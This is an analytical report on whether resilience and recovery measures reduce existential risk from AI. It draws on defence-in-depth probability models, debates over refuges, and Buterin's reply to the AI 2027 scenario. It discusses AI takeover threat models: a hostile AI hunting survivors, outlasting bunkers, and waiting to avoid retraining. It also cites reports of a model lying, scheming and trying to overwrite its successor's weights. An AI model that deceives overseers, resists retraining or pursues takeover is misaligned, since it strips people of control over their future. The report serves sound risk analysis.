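# Do Resilience and Recovery Measures Reduce Existential Risk from AI?

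## What resilience and recovery mean, and how they could lower existential risk

Resilience and recovery measures are preparations that help a society limit the damage from a disaster and rebuild afterwards. Examples include vaccine stockpiles, backup power for hospitals and stores of food. Proposals for dealing with artificial intelligence (AI) range from more secure software and cleaner indoor air to refuges, which are places such as stocked shelters or remote islands where people are especially likely to survive a global catastrophe. These measures change the world around AI systems, while other work on the dangers of AI tries to shape which systems exist, what they can do and who can use them.

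In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares people for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that adaptation receives about 27% of climate finance. They write that for AI systems of modest ability, much of the effort already goes into adaptation, but for more advanced systems, most attention goes to the systems themselves.

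Most people accept that a society can prepare for AI-written fraud or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The dispute is over whether preparation can also reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Since recovery from such a catastrophe is impossible, preparation can only help earlier, by making a disaster less likely to become permanent.

### Extinction, lock-in and disasters that people survive

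An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive. The second kind matters a great deal for AI. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys possible definitions of the term and gives several examples in which humanity survives. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. The second example is a case of lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can reverse.

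A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide, but humanity might still recover from it. Nick Bostrom made this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called such disasters "endurable" but added that this did not make them acceptable. One of his examples is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. Just after taking power, such a regime might look exactly like the permanent one that Greaves describes, even though people would eventually get out of it.

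The death toll is therefore a poor test of whether a catastrophe is existential. A plague that killed 90% of people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, could be existential without killing anyone.

Permanence is also a matter of probability. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very likely last until humanity goes extinct, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. She argues for treating humanity's "potential" as expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The dictatorship's takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe because it moves nearly all of the probability from much better futures to much worse ones. Greaves rejects defining potential as the best future that is still possible.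 Under that definition, the dictatorship would have destroyed none of humanity's potential, because the good future remains possible.

Greaves's argument implies, though she does not draw this conclusion, that recovery measures can be valuable even if they will probably fail. If some preparation raised the chance of overthrow from 1% to 5%, the regime would still probably last forever, but the preparation would recover some of the expected value lost in the takeover. Greaves also points out that nobody living shortly after such a takeover could know for certain that it was permanent. They would have to act on a guess about their chances, as do people deciding now whether to prepare.

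Greaves notes that intelligent and sentient successors might take humanity's place without great loss, and that some ethical views do not treat early extinction as enormously bad. Neither point changes how preparations work, so the plain reading, human extinction, is enough here.

### Three layers of defence

Disasters are common, but almost none comes close to killing everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains this by three layers of defence that a disaster would have to get through to do so.

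Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the first layer prevention. People tend to avoid and discourage visibly harmful activities, so a dangerous process must either need little human help or escape this discouragement, for instance because nobody foresaw the harm. The second layer is response. Once great harm is obvious, people cooperate to contain it, and a disaster only becomes global if it hampers that effort or has too much momentum for anyone to stop. A further layer of protection is that people live all over the planet. Some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food. To cause extinction, a global disaster must still reach all of them or stop the survivors from ever recovering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between layers are not crisp and that one activity may help at several stages.

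They turn the layers into a formula for the probability p that a given risk causes human extinction within some period, say by 2100:

p = c × g × e

- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in human extinction, given that it has become global.

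If terrorists release an engineered virus, c is the chance that they start a seriously harmful outbreak, g is the chance that quarantines and medicines fail to contain it, and e is the chance that the resulting pandemic kills everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. Because these factors multiply, the worst risks are those for which none of the three is small, and one reliable layer of defense is enough to bring p close to zero.

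Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction and leave aside the other outcomes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Arguments about AI have to cover those outcomes too, so from here on e is the probability that a global catastrophe becomes permanent, through extinction or lock-in, and p is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

The extension is fairly small, because the original scheme already includes slow and indirect routes to extinction. A collapse of civilisation might leave survivors who never rebuild and are later wiped out by a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Or people might move to a form of society that cannot adapt to new circumstances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such losses of ability could take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. With the wider e, a permanent loss counts even if the people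 who suffer it never die out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open and important question how likely a collapse is to be permanent, and much of the value of recovery measures depends on the answer.

Getting through one disaster with less damage can also help with the next, which a formula for a single risk leaves out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the airport was too congested to keep taxiing planes off the take-off route as usual. Similarly, a country still struggling with a pandemic or a crippled power grid would presumably be worse at noticing and stopping a misaligned AI, one that pursues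 goals its developers and users did not intend. Measures that shorten an ordinary crisis could therefore lower c and g for a far worse one.

### Two meanings of "resilience"

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their third layer "resilience", meaning humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe in a way that allows its long-term survival. They note that this is narrower than common usage. The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, for example, applies the word to any system, community or society that can resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard, which includes a town with good flood drains.

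Writers on AI policy use the word in the broad way. For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI, and they too acknowledge that other meanings exist. Adaptation, as they define it, takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and reduces the harm that follows. They sort it by the point at which it acts. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving away passwords:

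- A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to mount. This is avoidance.
- It can train employees to spot such emails and limit how many of them can open sensitive files, which is defence.
- It can keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. This counts as remedy.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which AI researchers from many countries set out what they agree needs study, uses the term "resilience" even more broadly. Recovery is one of many topics in its chapter on societal resilience. The chapter covers preparing for biological and cyber attacks and improving institutions' ability to recover from disruption, but also tracking how AI companies use their own unreleased models, giving AI agents (systems that act on their own) verifiable identities, and designing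 institutions so that people do not gradually lose influence to AI.

Much of this broad resilience affects c and g in the formula, and some of it could simply be called prevention. For example, Bernardi and colleagues' defences against losing control to AI decision-makers include investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish. Many readers would call that AI safety research, which others contrast with resilience.

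Two people can disagree about whether "resilience" helps against dangerous AI when one means secure computers, which are meant to stop an attack early, and the other means bunkers, which are meant to help people live through a defeat. Both could be right. Clarifying the term would settle only part of the dispute, though, because people also disagree about whether survivors could recover from a takeover.

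To keep separate disagreements distinct, this report defines prevention as measures that stop a catastrophe from starting, such as making AI systems safe before release. Response measures stop a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. Resilience measures are changes in society, outside the AI system, that reduce the damage from an AI-caused shock. Recovery measures are preparations that help survivors rebuild, or help people regain control, after a catastrophe. The report calls Cotton-Barratt's third layer "the last layer".

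The categories overlap on purpose. Resilience measures can act on any of the three factors. A hardened power grid may keep an attack from becoming a catastrophe, or keep a local catastrophe from becoming global, and stored food may keep people alive after a global catastrophe. Recovery measures act mainly on e.

### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers events that have little in common beyond the technology, and they present the last layer with very different tasks.

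- **Disasters people cause with AI:** a person, group or state uses AI as a tool for mass harm, for example to design a pathogen or to disable critical infrastructure.
- **Attacks by a rogue AI of limited power:** an AI system that is outside anyone's control and resists being stopped does serious damage, but cannot overpower humanity as a whole.
- **Takeover:** AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, and may or may not kill people afterwards.
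- **Slow loss of control:** people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any attack or sudden break.

The formula fits an AI-designed pandemic best, because the outbreak, its worldwide spread and its final outcome are separate stages with time between them. In an AI takeover, the stages may overlap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to keep them from interfering with its objectives. They expect the damage to grow by "leverage", meaning that it increases hugely in very few steps, which leaves few chances to respond. For a takeover, c is the chance that AI systems make a serious bid for power, g the chance that the bid succeeds worldwide, and e the chance that nobody ever reverses the result.

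Slow loss of control fits the ideas of resilience and recovery worst, because there may be no moment that anyone would call a catastrophe. Bernardi and colleagues describe how it could happen without anyone intending harm, as boards, ministries and military commands each find that an AI system seems to decide better or more cheaply than a person. Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions might help with this, but stocked shelters would not.

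### What a change in each factor is worth

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise anyone choosing which layer to fund against a single risk to compare how many times the money could halve each factor. Halving c, g or e halves p, so the best layer is the one where the money buys the most halvings. Comparing absolute reductions would be a mistake because their effect on p depends on the other two factors. For example, taking 0.1 off c lowers p by 0.1 × g × e.

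The rule tends to steer money away from factors close to 1, because halving a probability of 0.98 may be much harder than halving one of 0.02. In the paper's example, a large asteroid strike would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and there may be little anyone can do to reduce g. Money should then go to deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than to futile responses in between. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spending on all of them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. However, spreading the money tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

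They acknowledge that the rule ignores interactions between layers, which can help or hurt. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment but might also happen to hinder terrorists. They also acknowledge that the rule doesn't settle how to divide money between different risks. The formula still allows a comparison. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

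| | Pandemic | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| c, chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| g, chance that it becomes global | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| e, chance that it becomes permanent | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| p = c × g × e | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| p after lowering e by 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.074 |
| Reduction in p | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

Lowering e by 0.025 halves it for the pandemic, which reduces p from 0.001 to 0.0005. For the takeover, the same step only lowers e from 0.95 to 0.925, but it removes four times as much existential risk, 0.002 compared with 0.0005. This is because the value of each step depends on how likely the last layer is to come into play. That probability is c × g, which is 0.02 for the pandemic and 0.08 for the takeover.

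The last layer is not necessarily the best place to spend money against a takeover. With these numbers, lowering c from 0.1 to about 0.0974 would also save 0.002. In both cases the factor falls by roughly 2.6%, consistent with the halving rule, so the reduction that costs less should come first. That would be AI safety research if it can cut the chance of a takeover attempt by a fortieth for less money than recovery planning needs to cut the chance that a takeover is permanent by the same fraction.

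The arithmetic shows that a high e is not enough reason to dismiss recovery from a takeover. A high e means that most takeovers would be permanent, but with c and g as they stand in the table, every percentage point cut from e is still worthwhile. Anyone who calls recovery measures useless against takeover must therefore claim that no preparation could lower e, whether it is 0.95 or 0.999. If they also mean resilience in the broad sense, they must argue that a sturdier society could not lower c or g. The claim about e is empirical, and there is a serious reason to believe it. A takeover is an agency risk, in which an intelligent actor deliberately tries to reach everyone and can react to survival plans.

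## The case that they do little against AI

Most disasters, such as an asteroid strike or a war, leave survivors because some people happen to live far away, underground or under the sea. Many recovery plans count on such survivors, but sceptics argue that a hostile AI could deliberately find and kill them. The argument is clearest for refuges, which rely most on being out of reach.

### Refuges and "overkill"

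Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, examined proposals for well-stocked shelters with a constant staff trained to rebuild civilisation. Supporters had argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first considered who would probably survive without refuges. Switzerland has bunker space for its entire population, American nuclear submarines can stay under water for more than 90 days, and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology.

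He then treated each refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. If any of these conditions fails, the case for building the refuge is not distinctively strong. He checked the three conditions against more than a dozen proposed catastrophes, from supervolcanoes to nuclear war.

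Beckstead classed runaway AI, along with alien invasion, as an "overkill" scenario for refuges, because a very powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. He classed earthquakes and hurricanes as "underkill" because they are too small for a refuge to matter. He left the rise of a totalitarian regime out of his review, partly because refuges would do little about it, and the same presumably applies to an AI that keeps people alive under its rule.

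Beckstead found only two sudden disasters in which the people in a refuge might be the only survivors. One was the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing turns into long-lived fallout. He dismissed it because there is no public record of anyone building one and the fallout would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone. The other was a pandemic engineered to kill all humans. He was doubtful about this one too, because the attacker would have to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples, for instance by spraying the pathogen from aeroplanes.

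Beckstead gives his conclusion about runaway AI in two sentences and doesn't explain how an AI would find people or why it would want to. His conclusion also applies only to refuges. He guessed that stronger biosecurity, a larger general stock of food and skills, and ways to scale up food production quickly would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Most of these are resilience or recovery measures, so he is sceptical of refuges but not of preparation as a whole.

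### How an AI differs from an asteroid

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify disasters by how they could reach everyone. A ubiquity risk, such as a deadly gamma-ray burst, strikes everywhere that people could be. A vector risk, such as a pandemic, travels with people. Any other disaster would reach everyone only through extraordinary bad luck or because a human group or a machine was trying to make it do so. They call the deliberate case an agency risk.

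They class only one of the five example disasters in their table, the fast-learning AI agent, as an agency risk. An asteroid strike, by contrast, would kill the survivors by ruining their harvests.

The sceptical argument needs more than the label, and it is really several arguments that people tend to make in one breath.

A submarine crew can survive an asteroid impact because the asteroid's path doesn't depend on where the submarine is. An AI trying to kill everyone could search satellite images and supply records for survivors and send a weapon to every place where it found them. Living on a remote island would then delay an attack only by the time the weapon took to get there.

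An AI could also prepare for survival plans before anyone carried them out. Large shelters leave traces, such as building contracts and food deliveries. Beckstead recounts how a journalist exposed a top-secret Cold War bunker that the US government kept for Congress under a resort in West Virginia. An opponent that can search for refuges also weakens the usual reason for building many of them. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 10% chance of surviving (an invented figure). If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But an AI that works out how to find one refuge may be able to find the rest in the same way. If either all twenty survive or all twenty fail, the chance that any survives is only 10%.

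Waiting in a shelter also fails, because an AI would not fade with time as other hazards do. Dust settles after an asteroid strike, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Even cobalt-60, the radioactive material in a cobalt bomb's fallout, loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so only about a thousandth remains after 53 years. Beckstead notes that existing shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food, but someone could in principle stock one for decades. An AI could repair its hardware, copy itself and keep improving while the people underground used up their supplies. Their position would get worse the longer they stayed, and the AI would still be there when they came out. Recovery plans assume a period after the disaster in which to rebuild, and an AI catastrophe might not leave one.

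Finally, an AI might use the land, energy and materials that survivors need. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, thinks it likely that solar panels and data centres will cover the Earth's entire surface, according to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*. Survivors would then have nowhere to farm, even if no one meant them harm. Beckstead similarly argues that refuges are of little help against permanent environmental damage because they do not address the problem.

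### What each step assumes

All of these steps require a capable AI with global reach and some reason to remove or displace people, but they differ in how much capability, reach and motivation they require.

| Step | Capability | Motive | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI hunts for survivors | Can find and kill people in remote places | Wants nobody left alive | Everywhere people live |
| It counters survival plans | Can out-plan the people who are hiding | Wants people dead, or wants no possible rivals | Wherever people prepare or hide |
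| It does not fade | Can run and repair its power supply and hardware without human help | Wants to stay in charge | Every region where survivors could rebuild |
| It uses what survivors need | Can run industry on a planetary scale | Has a large aim and gives people's needs no weight | Most of the Earth's usable land |

Only an AI with the most hostile motive would hunt down every survivor. One that kills people only to prevent interference might stop once the remaining few were harmless, and tracking down the last fishing village would take resources.

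An AI doesn't have to be hostile for the last two rows of the table, persistence and resource use, to apply. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he argued that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. If he is right, an AI would probably be indifferent to people, which is enough for both rows. A sceptic can therefore doubt that an AI would hunt down every isolated survivor and still hold that people would never regain control. This makes persistence the most important step for existential risk, because even survivors left alone have lost humanity's potential if they can never rebuild or govern themselves.

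The assumptions also limit the argument to an AI that has taken over or is strong enough to do so. A virus that a terrorist designs with AI will not plan against survivors once the outbreak is over. A rogue AI of limited power may want to outlast its opponents, but people can cut off its electricity.

### Bunkers and settlements on Mars

The best-known plan for a bunker in connection with AI came from Sutskever, who told his team at OpenAI in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can think and reason at least as well as people. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the remark from *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao that draws on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Part of the exchange comes from people who were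 present. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded to Hetzner and Ivanova's request for comment.

Hetzner and Ivanova report that the reason for this plan was that governments all over the world would want so powerful a technology, so the scientists would need protection. The sceptical argument does not count against a bunker for that purpose, because soldiers and spies are ordinary dangers and a period of turmoil around the arrival of AGI might pass. The same bunker may still be useless against the AI.

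Even a refuge as distant as another planet might not protect people from AI, because superintelligent machines could follow them there. Elon Musk has given the safety of such a distant refuge as a reason for building rockets. *The control key* (2023) describes a visit that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, paid to Musk's rocket factory after the two met at a conference in 2012. Musk said that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Gizmodo quotes a version from *The New York Times* in which Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

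The two accounts agree that Hassabis raised AI as a danger, but only the second includes the claim that machines could follow people through space. That objection holds regardless of who made it. Distance protects people from a hazard that stays on Earth, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest settlements on other planets as a possible future guard against ubiquity risks, but don't suggest them for agency risks. An AI might not have to travel to harm a settlement on Mars, which would depend on computers for its air and water and could be reached by radio from Earth within minutes. The settlement would presumably also need spare parts from Earth for many years, so whoever controlled Earth could make it fail by not sending them.

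Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, however, that measures which still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down might help against agency risks as well as pandemics. Their example is an isolated, self-sufficient underground refuge that is always occupied. This seems to conflict with Beckstead's verdict, but agency risk covers a wide range of opponents, and Beckstead was considering one close to the most capable extreme. The case against refuges is weaker when the opponent is less capable. A doomsday cult with a stolen pathogen would also be trying to reach everyone, but it might well miss a shelter or run out of members.

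### Only one try

Refuges are meant to keep people alive, but resilience is also meant to let a society learn from a failure and do better the next time. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, deny that this is possible with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in the book that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival.

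In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains the "only one try" argument by comparing superintelligence with aviation. Pilots who died in failed aircraft left colleagues who could keep trying until they had a plane they could control. A failed attempt at superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who might have learnt from it. Adler points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, once people have worked out how to direct its goals, but they object to working this out by trial and error.

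Practising on weaker systems can improve developers' odds on the one attempt that counts, but it does not give them a second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), illustrates this with Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, shortly before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Its engineers could test it in a vacuum chamber, had experience from earlier probes, and knew the laws of physics. But the earlier probes were not exactly like this one, and part of the mission remained new however much they tested. The essay acknowledges that the probe might have failed even sooner if its engineers had had less experience.

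This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a series of AI shocks to make society more resilient. Surviving a wave of AI fraud, or even a large cyber attack, might teach people very little about a system that can overpower them. They also can't count on a smaller disaster to make them cautious. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, lists warning signs already visible to those who know where to look, including a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). According to the supplement, clear warning shots are unlikely, and they would help much more if people had already begun to prepare.

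The argument that people get a single try applies to the first AI system that gets out of control and is able to kill everyone or take over for good. If a weaker AI tries to take power earlier and fails, people get another chance, and how well they use it may depend on how much damage they have taken. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still reply that nobody should rely on the weaker AI moving first, because a system that understood its chances would have reason to wait until it could win.

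David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, makes this case most directly: "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger 2026). In January 2026, a research project on "human resilience infrastructure" asked him which capacities people and societies should cultivate for the AI age. He replied that the questions seemed to assume that humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes, and he thinks that human extinction could be more likely than not, whether it comes quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually. The main step he called for was an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

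Resilience measures plainly have no value after extinction, but the same is true of pensions and hospitals, and it doesn't follow that resilience measures cannot make extinction less likely. Krueger himself allows that mitigations other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. He was also answering a survey that asked largely about cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities, which are easier to call irrelevant to a rogue AI than secure computers or controls on dangerous biological materials. His essay makes a strong case about priorities, because if a ban is achievable and would work, putting money and political attention elsewhere could do great harm.

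### Hiding is not the only defence

The sceptical argument is strong against hiding and waiting. Both leave the AI in control of the world and give it time, and neither makes it harder for the AI to gain power in the first place. But an AI would first have to acquire weapons in every region and factories that run without people, perhaps by breaking into computers, deceiving or paying people, or releasing a pathogen. Measures that make any of this harder can reduce c, the chance that a catastrophe starts, or g, the chance that it becomes global. They can therefore help even if e, the chance that it becomes permanent, is almost 1.

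Such measures have an easier task than a bunker, which has to stay safe for as long as the AI lasts. Secure software only has to deter the AI from making an attempt, or hold until people notice the attempt and shut the system down. The AI could still study the defences and plan around them, as it could with a bunker, and it might wait before acting. But waiting would be risky, since its developers might detect its aims, retrain it or replace it.

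Whether this matters depends on disputed claims. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but finds that their book proves a fair bit less than it states. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Resilience measures could affect the answers to the last two.

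A sceptic can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would get through secure software as easily as it would find a bunker. That is hard to deny for an AI far more capable than its human opponents. But an AI only slightly more capable than they are might need several things to go right at once, and could fail because one of them took a week longer than planned.

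## The case that a sturdier society lowers AI risk

If a week's delay in one step can make a takeover attempt fail, ordinary defences are worth having even against a hostile AI. Bernardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more everyday problem. They expect controls on AI systems to become harder to enforce as more people learn to build such systems, and they want society to be ready for the ones the controls miss.

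### Why controls on models are not enough

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would apply to more and more small companies, and perhaps one day to private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. A rule covering only the most capable models of the day might remain workable for longer, but it would miss older models that are still dangerous.

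Safeguards built into a model don't solve the problem either. Some developers release models without them, and people who have a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Safeguards that do hold can block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses questions about virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it will also refuse medical students who ask for help with their studies.

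Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on development and spread, while avoidance, defence and remedy act on what comes later. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid:

- For avoidance, states can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and can get better at spotting intruders in critical networks before they strike.
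- For defence, grid operators can use AI to find and patch the flaws themselves, and can warn each other about attacks.
- For remedy, hospitals can install backup power, cities can rehearse restarting the grid, and governments can compensate people who suffer losses.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to think of measures that people might otherwise miss. They make no claim about how well any of these measures would work.

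New models keep appearing, so one round of preparation isn't enough. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, consider possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure the results. Testers might find, for example, that a new model is good at attacking the industrial software used in the grid. Engineers would then decide which systems to patch and which to disconnect, and later attack their own network to test the changes. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H have already invested in hardening infrastructure because they expect AI to find more software flaws. But the cycle can be very slow, as when societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues want companies to release powerful models in stages, partly to give everyone else more time to prepare.

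### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the case for defences applies to AI takeover as well as misuse. His essay is a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and soon has AI systems far beyond human ability. China steals one of its models and stays only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds an AI that serves a small committee. In the other, it keeps racing. The AI encourages the government to use it ever more widely, oversees a rapid build-up of robots, and then kills everyone with a bioweapon.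 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though he accepted that any particular detail might be unlikely.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) leaves aside whether superhuman AI could arrive as soon as the AI 2027 scenario assumes, though he expects it later. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

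Buterin starts with the bioweapon. In the scenario, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the people left in bunkers and submarines. Buterin proposes cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light. He also wants tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, monitoring that spots unfamiliar viruses in the environment, and products that communities can make locally to strengthen people's immune systems.

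Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. An outbreak stops growing once R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, falls to 1 or below. Textbooks commonly put R0 for measles at 12 to 18, so an eighteenfold cut would be just enough to stop measles, as he claims, but a tenfold cut would not. The multiplication also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

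Hacking could disable all of this, but Buterin is more hopeful about computer security than most experts, as he acknowledges. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finding tool would find many flaws, but developers with similar tools could find them before releasing their software. Buterin expects bugs to persist where security doesn't matter much or where people's intentions are hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. One piece of evidence he cites, a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, is thin because it comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile.

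The AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. To counter this, Buterin wants more varied sources of information and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and serve their users' interests. Such an assistant would be less capable than the AI doing the persuading, but it would help its user resist. Since it would take a long time for everyone to adopt one, he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make the key decisions.

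These defences depend on one another. Buterin lists three preconditions: local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI cannot hack every region's defences at once, and it cannot stop people from wanting to defend themselves. The defences also depend on no single AI getting far ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a few companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, which is closer to the world Buterin wants than one dominated by OpenBrain.

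But an AI nearly as capable as the leading one protects people only if it sides with them. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the American side trades resources in deep space for the cooperation of China's misaligned AI. Two misaligned AIs could make a similar bargain at humanity's expense.

Buterin calls his arguments speculative and warns against treating them as near-certain. He claims only that the AI's clean victory in the scenario is unlikely, not that people would win a biological war against it. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone could build these defences in time.

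### Policy for people who disagree about the future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, support resilience but don't expect anything like the scenario in *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They think experts will keep disagreeing about this. They also don't trust cost-benefit calculations to settle it, because nobody has similar past cases or a precise model to derive the probabilities from.

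They therefore look for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. Resilience appeals to them because it means acting before harm occurs so as to be better placed to limit it, without having to know exactly which harm is coming. They recommend three groups of measures whatever the future of AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as the free press;
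- building up expertise and capacity, for example by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on AI risks;
- preparing for specific dangers with early warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Their fourth group includes open releases of AI models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one. They concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue the measures cautiously and stay ready to change course.

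This concession affects Buterin's case too, because he also wants powerful AI to be widely available. Better hospitals and cleaner air are useful under almost any forecast, but spreading powerful AI makes society safer only if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers or a rogue AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and will then overcome the limits their argument relies on.

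Resilience measures could reduce AI risk in four ways. They could close routes of attack, slow an attack, deter an AI from attempting one, or make governments less inclined to race and to strike first.

### Closing routes of attack

Anyone who wants to make a bioweapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill after an AI has explained the theory. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) therefore proposes screening synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. It also proposes having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls. These measures lower c, the chance that a catastrophe starts, whether the attacker learnt from an AI or a textbook.

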